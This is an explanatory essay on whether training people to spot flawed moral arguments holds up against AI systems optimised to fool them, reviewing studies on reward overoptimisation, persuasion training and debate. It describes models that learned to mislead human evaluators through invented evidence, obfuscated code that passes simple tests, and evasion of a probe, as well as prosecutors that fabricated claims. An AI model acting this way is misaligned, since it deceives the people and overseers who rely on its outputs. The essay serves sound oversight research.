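Suppose a generator is designed to get people to accept the argument that Mara does right to keep her savings because she has a right to them. It writes 200 versions, which all depend on the same shift in the meaning of "right" but differ in wording, examples and tone. It then scores each version with a proxy evaluator, perhaps a small model trained on past verdicts, and keeps the one with the highest score. All the improvement comes from this selection, so the generator doesn't need any information about why people accept that version, and its writing ability doesn't have to improve.

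Even a poor proxy for evaluators' judgements can make a difference. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) tested whether people can tell AI-written personal profiles, such as those on dating sites, from profiles written by real people. In the main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52% of the time, but they tended to make the same mistakes. For example, they took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although the AI profiles mentioned family just as much. Models trained on these judgements could predict new ones with about 58% accuracy, not much better than chance.

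The researchers then generated many new profiles, kept the 20% that the models rated most likely to pass as human, and showed a sample of these to new participants. Participants thought humans had written 65.7% of the selected profiles, compared with 51.6% of the unselected AI profiles and 51.7% of the real ones. Flawed arguments selected in the same way might likewise seem sounder than sound ones. But a dating profile contains no reasoning to check, so people who read a moral argument carefully may be harder to fool.

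### Cue removal

The flawed arguments in a fixed pool often share features besides their flaws. For example, their author may have tended to end them confidently, or taken most of the examples of equivocation from words like "right" and "good". A student who gets feedback can learn, perhaps without noticing, to rely on these features because they help predict the correct verdict within the pool.

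Suppose a course leaves students suspicious of any argument that repeats a moral word. A generator that has read the syllabus, or seen enough verdicts, could rewrite the argument about Mara:

> The money belongs to Mara, so she is entitled to refuse. Nobody can object when people stay within their rights. So she does nothing wrong if she refuses.

No moral word appears twice, but the argument is no better than before. The second sentence is true if "object" means using force to stop her, and false if it means criticising her.

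Training does seem to teach people to look for specific signs. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), the share of analysts' written comments that named a concrete clue instead of a general impression rose from 33.2% before a 30-minute training session to 41.7% after it. Only 11 of the 24 analysts commented both times, so part of the change may come from who chose to comment.

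A generator can also use a list of signs as a guide to what to avoid. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) makes this point about published guidelines for spotting fake product reviews. Signs can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that detectors of AI-written text did very well on the collection they had learned from but much worse when the subject matter or the generator changed. Many had apparently learned the stylistic quirks of one collection.

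In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) came close to testing cue removal on people. They asked five frequent users of AI writing tools to tell AI-written articles from human ones. After four rounds, they paid each person to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro model to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook.

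One of the five relied heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author. This person caught at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 16.7% in the fourth, because o1-pro happened to use contractions and slang. They then caught none of the articles written with the guidebook, but most of the drop had come before it was introduced. The other four people did much better, which is some evidence that the gain from training can survive.

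### Goodhart's law

Both mechanisms are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant quote the economist Charles Goodhart's own wording from 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

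An evaluator can't observe soundness directly, so she goes by how sound an argument seems. That is a reasonable measure as long as nobody is trying to influence it, but it becomes less reliable once a generator optimises its arguments to seem sound.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways this can happen. Regressional Goodhart best fits selection, because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the errors in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is related to skill, but the tallest candidates will not be the most skilful. Flawed arguments are a more extreme case because they give no support to their conclusions, so any increase in their apparent soundness is entirely error.

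Cue removal is closer to extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds over the familiar range breaks down outside it. Arguments without the warning signs were usually sound in the fixed pool, but the absence of those signs is very weak evidence that one of the generator's new arguments is sound.

Goodhart's law can also work against the generator, since a proxy's score is only a measure of what people will accept. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human verdicts are expensive, so they used a large model in place of people and trained smaller proxies to predict its preferences. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With more answers to choose from, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. They fitted the pattern with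 this curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

R is the large model's score, n is the number of answers, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The score peaks when d equals α/(2β). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation before the score fell. A generator that optimises too hard against a crude proxy could therefore produce arguments that score well on the proxy but don't persuade people.

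### A toy model with ten candidates

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much selection might reduce the gain from training. Suppose that untrained people have a d′ of 1.0 and trained people a d′ of 1.5, so the gain is 0.5. For each item, the generator writes 10 flawed candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 10 averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

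Suppose also that the proxy's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human judgement. This means that an argument one standard deviation above the mean on the proxy will, on average, seem only half a standard deviation stronger to people. The selected arguments therefore seem stronger by about:

0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77

A formula from Gao and colleagues for regressional Goodhart gives the same answer. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, which both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the true score and the noise in proportion to their variances. A correlation of 0.5 means the noise has three times the variance of the true score, so only a quarter of the increase in the proxy score is real. If the true score has a standard deviation of 1, the proxy score has a standard deviation of 2. The proxy score therefore rises by 2 × 1.54 = 3.08,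 and a quarter of that is again 0.77.

The sound arguments have not changed, so if the strengths of both kinds of argument still have a variance of one, d′ falls by 0.77 in each group, to 0.23 for untrained people and 0.73 for trained people. If each group originally put its cut-off halfway between the two kinds of argument and leaves it there, the fooling rate rises from 31% to 61% for untrained people and from 23% to 51% for trained people. Both groups perform much worse, but the training gain in d′ is still 0.5.

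### When the proxy fits trained people better

Training could make people easier to predict. Graduates of the same course have learned the same signs and share the same gaps, while untrained readers go wrong in many different ways. The generator may also have built its proxy from graduates' verdicts. Suppose the proxy's correlation with human judgement is therefore 0.5 for trained people but only 0.2 for untrained people.

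The selected arguments still seem 0.77 stronger to the trained group, but only 0.31 stronger to the untrained group. Trained people still score 0.73, but untrained people now score 0.69, so the gain shrinks from 0.50 to 0.04.

The table also includes a generator that writes 100 candidates, the best of which is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates | Correlation, untrained | Correlation, trained | Untrained d′ | Trained d′ | Gain |
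|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | – | – | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

A negative d′ means flawed arguments seem sounder on average than sound ones, much as the selected profiles seemed more human than real ones. If the gain is negative, trained people do worse than untrained people on these arguments. Trained people could still do better on ordinary arguments, because the generator selected these to exploit what the course taught.

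The gain starts at 0.5 and falls by the difference between the two correlations multiplied by the expected maximum. With correlations of 0.2 and 0.5, it reaches zero at about 13 candidates. When the correlations are equal, it stays at 0.5 however many candidates the generator writes, even after both groups have become useless as judges.

Something similar happens when researchers use one AI model to pick hard questions for testing others. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tried this with 18 language models. The selected questions were harder for the models in general, but especially hard for versions of the model that had picked them. The ranking of the models also depended on which model picked the questions. A comparison of trained and untrained people could likewise depend on whose verdicts went into the proxy.

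Performance and gain are therefore separate questions. Whether graduates can safely screen AI-written moral advice depends on their d′ and fooling rate on adapted arguments, and a score of 0.73 is discouraging whatever untrained people would have scored. The gain matters when deciding whether the course is worth running. If it is still 0.5, cancelling the course would make people even easier to fool.

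Measuring the gain requires an untrained control group to judge the same adapted arguments. In both ten-candidate cases, graduates fall from 1.50 to 0.73, so a researcher who tested only graduates couldn't tell whether the training still helped. Comparing the graduates' new score with the untrained group's old score of 1.0 would be even more misleading, because the training would seem harmful in both cases.

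Fooling rates alone would also mislead the researcher by making the trained group look worse. With correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 and unchanged cut-offs, trained people accept 51% of the selected flawed arguments, compared with 42% for untrained people. But trained people also accept more of the sound arguments, 77% compared with 69%, and are slightly better at telling the two kinds apart.

### Why a gain might survive

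Cue removal works because a generator can remove the sign of a flaw without fixing the flaw. An evaluator who checks the inference itself gives it less to exploit. She can hold each key term to one meaning throughout, or change the facts and see whether the argument changes with them. If she fixes the meaning of "object" in the rewritten argument about Mara, either the second sentence is false or the conclusion doesn't follow, depending on the meaning she chooses. If the generator repairs the argument, she is right to accept it. Otherwise, to get past her, it has to make the check harder, for instance by hiding the step in a long discussion.

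Selecting arguments would also achieve little against such an evaluator. The toy model assumes that some flawed arguments seem much stronger than others, but if she usually finds the flaw, most of them will seem about equally weak to her. If their apparent strength varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, choosing the best of 10 could raise it by only about 0.31, even with a perfect proxy.

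Russell and colleagues' results offer some encouragement. A majority vote of their five annotators was right about all 60 articles in the guidebook round. The annotator who paid most attention to how an article flowed and whether its details had a purpose caught all 30 AI articles and raised no false alarms. The guidebook included instructions to avoid typical AI vocabulary, and fewer of the annotators' correct explanations mentioned vocabulary (42.3%, down from 57.1% for the articles that o1-pro wrote without the guidebook). But the annotators still had other clues, such as the AI articles' repeated use of titles like "Dr." and "Prof.".

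But the attack was weak. The model followed written instructions, and nobody selected articles by how well they fooled the annotators or revised them after seeing the verdicts. The majority vote worked well partly because the five people looked for different things. Graduates of one course might all look for the same things, so a majority vote might protect them less. Judging whether an article flows naturally is also a different task from checking an inference.

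Even a real check can become predictable, and a model could then be optimised to pass it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model optimised for approval could write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran on them. A course would probably have to teach several ways of checking an argument, and students would have to choose which to use for each argument.

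### Where the toy model would fail

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and the profile experiments suggest a lower figure. Keeping the top fifth of a bell curve raises the average by 1.40 standard deviations, and the increase from 51.6% to 65.7% corresponds to 0.36 standard deviations in how human the profiles seemed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a correlation of about 0.26, at which choosing the best of 10 would lower d′ by 0.40 instead of 0.77. Wen and colleagues' proxy for people checking computer programs had a correlation of 0.59 with those people's verdicts, but that figure covers correct and incorrect programs together. A proxy can correlate fairly well with verdicts on such a mixture just by separating correct programs from incorrect ones. The toy model needs the correlation among flawed arguments only, which is probably lower.

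The correlation may also change as the generator optimises harder. The model assumes that the proxy's errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, the relationship can reverse among the highest-scoring candidates, so that a better proxy score goes with a worse true score. People would then be safer from a generator that wrote 10,000 candidates than from one that wrote 100. But what fools a proxy sometimes fools people too. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems that were harder for small models to catch were also harder for people to catch.

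The proxy may also not fit trained people better, as assumed. A new course may have only a few hundred graduates, so verdicts from them would be harder to collect than verdicts from untrained people. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law relating the results to the amount of data, so it is unclear how many verdicts a proxy for graduates would need. A generator with too few might have to practise on untrained people. If the correlations were 0.5 for untrained people and 0.2 for trained people, choosing the best of 10 arguments would raise the apparent gain from 0.50 to 0.96. But a generator could make up for a lack of verdicts by turning the syllabus's list of flaws and warning signs into a proxy, without asking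 any graduates.

Real candidates are not independent either. Ten arguments from the same AI system may be near copies of one another, so choosing the best of them achieves less than the model predicts. A generator that trains on the verdicts can achieve more than the model predicts, because it isn't limited to the best of what it would have written anyway. The assumption that variances stay at one matters less. Selected arguments differ less from one another than unselected ones, but with a correlation of 0.5 the variance in apparent strength falls only to about 0.84.

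Group averages also hide large differences between people. One annotator in Russell and colleagues' study went from catching most AI articles to catching none, while others barely changed. A group d′ of 0.73 could include some people who resist almost everything and others who have lost all their skill. Averaging over arguments similarly hides differences between them, which matters because an opponent may need only one argument to succeed.

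Finally, the model assumes that only the flawed arguments go through selection. If the sound arguments went through the same selection, with the same proxy and the same correlations, they would seem stronger by the same amount and d′ would not change. Honest advisers also try to make sound arguments as convincing as possible, so a test that optimises only the flawed ones may make trained people look easier to fool than they would be in practice.

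## What happened when AI systems were optimised against people?

The toy model uses invented numbers, but researchers have also optimised real AI systems against people, or against models that imitate people. In most of these experiments the optimisation worked, and people approved more wrong answers, made more mistakes in simple tasks or changed their opinions further. The main counterevidence comes from debates, in which a second AI system argued against the first and people answered more accurately. None of the experiments asked people to find the flaw in a moral argument, so the sizes of the effects matter less than how the systems achieved them.

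### A model trained for approval

Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. A developer collects people's judgments of a model's outputs, trains a second model, called a proxy evaluator, to predict those judgments, and then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well with the proxy. The developer wants correct outputs, but the training rewards outputs the proxy predicts people will approve. The researchers did not tell the models to deceive anyone.

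In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. With the passage in front of them, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and they could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after optimisation.

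For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two proxies as rewards. They trained one on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For code, they used a simple rule as the reward.

| Task and reward | Fooling rate, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after | Change in approval |
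|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Code | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The fooling rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after optimisation. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

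People probably became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones in all three cases. The higher fooling rates aren't enough to show this, because the optimisation also applied to correct outputs and could have raised approval of those too. The other columns make a rough estimate possible, since approving a wrong output adds to both approvals and errors, while approving a correct one adds to approvals and removes an error. On code, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. By the same calculation, wrong answers received 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the other reward, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approval of right ones fell by 4.8. These figures are approximate because correctness did change a little.

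The result seems to come from most of the evaluators rather than a few gullible ones. After optimisation, 71% or 76% of the reading evaluators made more errors, depending on the reward, as did 90% of those who checked code. People also kept trying. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after optimisation, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the optimised programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

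Wen and colleagues also optimised models for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. The misleading outputs therefore came from rewarding a proxy for approval, rather than from reinforcement learning by itself.

### How a simple rule stood in for people

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a proxy, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. The evaluators relied heavily on running a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available for its problem, counting a test as simple if many of the original model's programs could pass it.

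The rule predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The program's correctness was a weaker predictor (0.49).

This supports the idea that a generator could use the graduates' syllabus to build a proxy for them, without collecting their verdicts. But running a program on a few inputs is an unusually easy check to imitate. It would be much harder to write a rule that predicts whether a graduate will notice that "right" has changed meaning.

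### What the models learned to do

Before optimisation, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, or invent evidence irrelevant to the question. After optimisation, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. When asked whether moving money to open-access journals would improve publications or bring publishers more funds, the optimised model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator. The model also picked misleading fragments from the passage and made arguments that seemed coherent but contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

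The optimised code model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed them all, even though those tests were not used in training. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. The optimised model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This cue removal happened without anyone giving the model a list of cues.

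Arguments with subtle causal mistakes are most similar to sophistical moral arguments. Invented evidence is different, because training people to spot equivocation won't help them detect a lie, such as a friend's false claim that Mara's rent is due next month. The reading questions also gave people only three minutes, and few can read several thousand words carefully in that time, let alone check quotations against them. The argument about Mara's rights takes a few seconds to read, and readers can find its flaw without checking another text. The rise of about 24 points on reading questions is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen with short moral arguments and no time limit.

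Checking the model's internal activity did not help either. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect bad outputs from this activity. Such a probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' optimised model.

All the evaluators were fairly skilled, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare people of different ability. Their warm-up examples taught evaluators to use the interface, not to recognise misleading arguments. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation can harm experienced people's judgement, but not whether special training would have protected them. The result is also dated, because both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. A stronger model might mislead people more skilfully,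 or it might earn approval more often by being right.

### Steering simple choices

An older set of experiments used an adaptive adversary against people in tasks that involved no arguments. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded how people behaved in a task without an opponent and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained an adversary against this network, which could easily play many thousands of rounds. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

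In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and some choices earned them a cent. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary had learned to place rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose it, so they rarely saw those rewards. When someone drifted away from the target, it briefly placed more rewards there to bring them back.

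In another task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and not press it when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. The second shape appeared in 10% of 350 trials, and the adversary could choose only when it appeared. It put more of those trials towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary had no access to participants' responses, so it relied only on what it had learned about people in general.

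The last task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible played the trustee against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also succeeded in training a version to make both players' earnings equal, so the method can serve a benign goal too.

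An attack trained on a proxy for people can also work on real people. In the task with the squares, the adversary steered the imitation to the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70% of the time, so most of what it had learned carried over. Attacks did not carry over well between very different kinds of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a separate adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. It steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but the imitation of people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary tuned to people managed 55.2% against Q-learning. Trained and untrained evaluators probably differ much less than people and Q-learning do, since a course changes only some of how people judge.

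Choice tasks are weaker evidence about arguments because they give people nothing to inspect. Someone who prefers the target square isn't reasoning badly, since that square had rewarded them more often and they couldn't see the rewards they had missed. An evaluator can reread an argument and find the flaw. The tasks are also simple enough that a network with at most ten units can imitate people usefully, and there is no reason to expect the same for moral judgement. The method of training an AI system on imitated people before using it on real ones does carry over to arguments.

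In a 2026 follow-up, *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the squares task and the key-pressing task with a four-unit network, small enough to study directly. They argue that the adversary shifts the preference to which people keep returning, rather than pushing them one choice at a time. In the squares task, this resting preference after unrewarded choices went from −0.24 to +1.11 in log odds, equivalent to a shift in probability from about 44% to 75%. People's prior habits predicted how susceptible they would be (r = −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent between the options. If evaluators' weaknesses were as predictable, an adversary could target only the most vulnerable graduates of a course. They may not be, because a habit of choosing one square has little in common with a habit of misjudging inferences.

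### Models trained to persuade

The models in the reading and code experiments became misleading as a by-product of their training. Since 2025, several groups have deliberately trained language models to change minds, usually with simulated people as the audience.

The clearest evidence on deception comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a simulated juror of the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a larger model could check whether the prosecutor had invented any. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in guilt rose.

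Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who started out 10% sure of guilt, the smaller of two models raised that belief by 49 percentage points on average before training and by 86 points after it. The models also became more deceptive, going from about one invented claim per case to more than six. They distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror. This behaviour carried over to conversations where a model had to persuade a house buyer to attend a viewing or a patient to eat better, though these were unlike the training cases.

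The smaller model used invented evidence in 73% of cases after training against a juror who began 50% sure, and in close to 100% after training against the stubborn juror. Graduates of a course on moral arguments might also be harder to persuade, and a generator optimised against them might learn to invent facts instead of improving its reasoning. A graduate who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises would miss the invented facts. The comparison is loose, though, because the stubborn juror started with a low opinion of the case and had no special skill at spotting bad arguments.

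Deception worked, but Wei and colleagues found that arguments using logical appeals also tended to produce larger changes of belief. The reward did not favour honest methods over dishonest ones. When they subtracted points for misaligned tactics, the models used less than half as many, while their persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped only briefly if the reward stayed the same. The models may not have invented all of their claims deliberately, since they sometimes judged their own inventions to be genuine evidence, and did so more often as training went on.

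No human juror took part. The same language model played the juror and checked the prosecutor's tactics, so its flaws could affect both roles. Some of the tactics may work only on a simulated juror. For example, one trained prosecutor urged the juror to "update your belief", which a real juror would probably find odd.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model with three billion parameters to shift a simulated reader's opinion on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of conversation, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The model also became more persuasive to two other simulated readers not used in training. The shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points for one, but only slightly for the other. The model had evidently learned something more general than one reader's weaknesses. The 45 human participants only checked whether the simulated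 reader's changes of mind seemed reasonable. Cheng and You found that models in their experiments mostly appealed to evidence, credibility and impact. They did not measure whether the evidence was true, so their results don't show whether deception rose with persuasiveness.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested their models on people. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise tended to refuse to write persuasive text. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had changed people's minds more. Each of 835 Americans then read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and gave an opinion before and after each one. Every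 text from a model was tailored to the reader, while a control group read neutral texts.

The model trained on persuasive arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the one trained only on conspiracy websites. The final training stage added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that optimising for what persuades people can be harder than it looks. But the final stage reused the arguments from the stage before it, so there may have been little left to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues also cite a much larger political study, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, in which prompting and this kind of later training increased persuasiveness far more than model size did.

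Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure deception either. Changing an opinion is also different from accepting a flawed argument as sound. Someone can see that an argument for abolishing the penny is weak and still become more favourable to the idea, or can change their mind because the argument is good. The evidence that deception rises with deliberate training for persuasion therefore comes from the simulated courtroom, and the evidence from people covers only persuasion.

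### Two opposing debaters

All these systems argued unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI systems with and without an opponent. Judges answered reading questions from the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used, but could not see the story each question was about. In a debate, two AI systems that had read the story defended opposing answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", a single system defended one answer, which was wrong half of the time. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and the judges knew to trust only those.

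The researchers made the systems more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Language models acting as judges picked the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants, which argued without an opponent, became more persuasive. Selecting arguments this way helped debaters more when they had the right answer and consultants more when they had the wrong one.

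People also did better with debates. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. Their mistakes after a consultancy came mostly when the consultant defended the wrong answer. The comparison shows that people judge better when the system has an opponent, but it used systems at a single level of persuasiveness, so it doesn't establish that people become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. That finding comes from the language-model judges, though people may follow the same trend.

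An equally strong opponent can point out flaws to the evaluator. If one system defends Mara's refusal with the argument from rights and its opponent objects that "right" has changed meaning, the evaluator only has to check whether the objection is correct, which is usually easier than discovering the equivocation herself. Optimising both systems also makes the case against a flawed argument more convincing, along with the argument itself. In the experiment, people's accuracy did not change when Khan and colleagues let them question the debaters, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the opponent.

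This protection may not fully apply to moral arguments. Khan and colleagues stress that their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a different story to support the wrong answer. Moral disputes often depend on facts that nobody has verified, or on principles that no quotation could settle. An equivocation is easier to expose because the words that change meaning are in the argument itself.

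The opponent also has to be good enough to find the flaw. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. A generator that had spent weeks learning to fool graduates might easily beat an opponent without similar preparation. Khan and colleagues also used models whose training had encouraged honesty, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. They cite earlier results that were less encouraging. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions, and in a 2023 study, Michael and colleagues found no benefit from AI debaters.

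A debate about a conclusion can also reward a sophistical argument. The reading judges had to choose the right answer, and a debater could lead them to it with a bad argument. If two systems debated whether Mara does wrong, the one defending her might win with the argument from rights, and the judge's verdict about Mara would still be reasonable. To test evaluators, the systems would have to debate whether a particular argument supports its conclusion.

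Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, optimised the written instructions given to AI debaters, with language models as the only judges. They started with 35 instructions in seven styles, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, they kept the more persuasive half of each style and had a model write variants of those. In a run with ten questions, the instructions that won more debates also led judges to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. But in an example run with 100 questions, rational instructions performed best for most of the 20 generations, until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This suggests that an advantage for honest arguments early in optimisation may not last, though another run might have gone differently, and the result doesn't mean the judges became less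 accurate.

Outside an experiment, people often hear an argument without anyone there to oppose it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Mara acted wrongly is in much the same position as a judge who hears from a lone consultant. In that setup, optimisation lowered judges' accuracy. A course could teach students to come up with the missing objections themselves, but the debate experiments don't show whether people can do that well enough, because another AI system always supplied the objections.

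### The direct test

A test of whether training still helps against an adaptive AI would have to teach people to recognise plausible but unsound arguments, optimise a model against those people, and compare their judgements of the new arguments with those of an untrained group. None of these studies did all three. Wen and colleagues optimised models for people's approval but didn't teach anyone to resist them. Fan and colleagues trained people but did not optimise the AI agents against them. The guidebook attack by Russell and colleagues concerned who wrote a text, not whether its reasoning was sound. Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to write misleading solutions, but against small models instead of people.

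Optimising an AI system can make hurried people without special training accept many more wrong answers, but these experiments don't establish whether teaching moral reasoning protects people from such a system. Compared with untrained people, graduates of a moral reasoning course might lose less of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the same amount, or more.

Wen and colleagues' data provide slight evidence that some people can resist. Between a quarter and a third of the evaluators on the reading task made no more errors after optimisation than before. They may have had a better way of checking arguments that a course could teach. But each person judged only a limited number of outputs, so chance could account for many of these cases. The study also did not compare evaluators by ability, so we can't tell from it what set them apart.

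## How can anyone tell that an optimised moral argument is flawed?

Wen and colleagues could tell when their models had misled someone because every reading question had a right answer and every program either passed its full set of tests or failed it. Mathematics is similar, since a checker can compare a solution with the known answer and check its steps. Moral arguments have no answer key. Even a conclusion that nearly everyone accepts can't serve as one, because flawed arguments can reach it too. When two careful readers disagree about whether the reasons are good enough, no calculation will show which is right. A researcher can't calculate a fooling rate or d′ without knowing which arguments are flawed, so the test depends on solving this problem.

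### Planting a flaw

One partial solution is for the researcher to plant the flaws herself. She starts with an argument that several careful readers judge sound, changes one step so that the argument no longer supports its conclusion, and records which step she changed. She then knows where the flaw is without having to settle the moral question.

Suppose Tomas is moving house on Saturday and has asked Mara, who is free that day, to help. The original argument might be:

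> Mara promised Tomas a day's work if he painted her kitchen, and he did, so she owes him the work. People should repay what they owe. So Mara should help Tomas move house on Saturday.

The altered version is:

> Mara got her job only because Tomas left it for a better one, so she owes the job to him. People should repay what they owe. So Mara should help Tomas move house on Saturday.

Each version has 35 words and the same conclusion, so neither length nor opinions about Mara will help an evaluator tell them apart. The altered version fails at the step where it applies "People should repay what they owe" to Mara. If "owe" means having a debt, the first sentence doesn't show that she has one. If it means having benefited from someone's actions, the second sentence is false, because people don't have to repay everyone whose choices happened to help them.

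Someone might dispute even the original argument by objecting that carrying furniture is harder than painting a kitchen, so the researcher has to consult careful readers before she changes anything. In a longer argument, she must also check that no other passage supports the conclusion once the altered step fails.

### How optimisation strains the label

Suppose that a generator must rewrite the altered argument until graduates of a course accept it. They have studied equivocation, so they reject the first attempts. The generator then writes a version in which Mara got the job because Tomas recommended her. "Owe" still changes meaning, but Tomas has now done her a favour, and many people think that a favour creates a duty to do something in return, though others disagree if nobody asked for the favour. The argument now depends on a disputed premise, and a reader who accepts it may simply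 hold a different moral view from the researcher.

The generator might also mention that Tomas has a bad back and leave out that he has hired movers. Every short argument leaves something out, so reviewers could disagree about whether this omission is serious enough to count as a flaw. Or it might add that Mara promised Tomas she would return the favour whenever he asked. The argument is then sound and graduates who accept it are right, but the researcher's records still list it as flawed.

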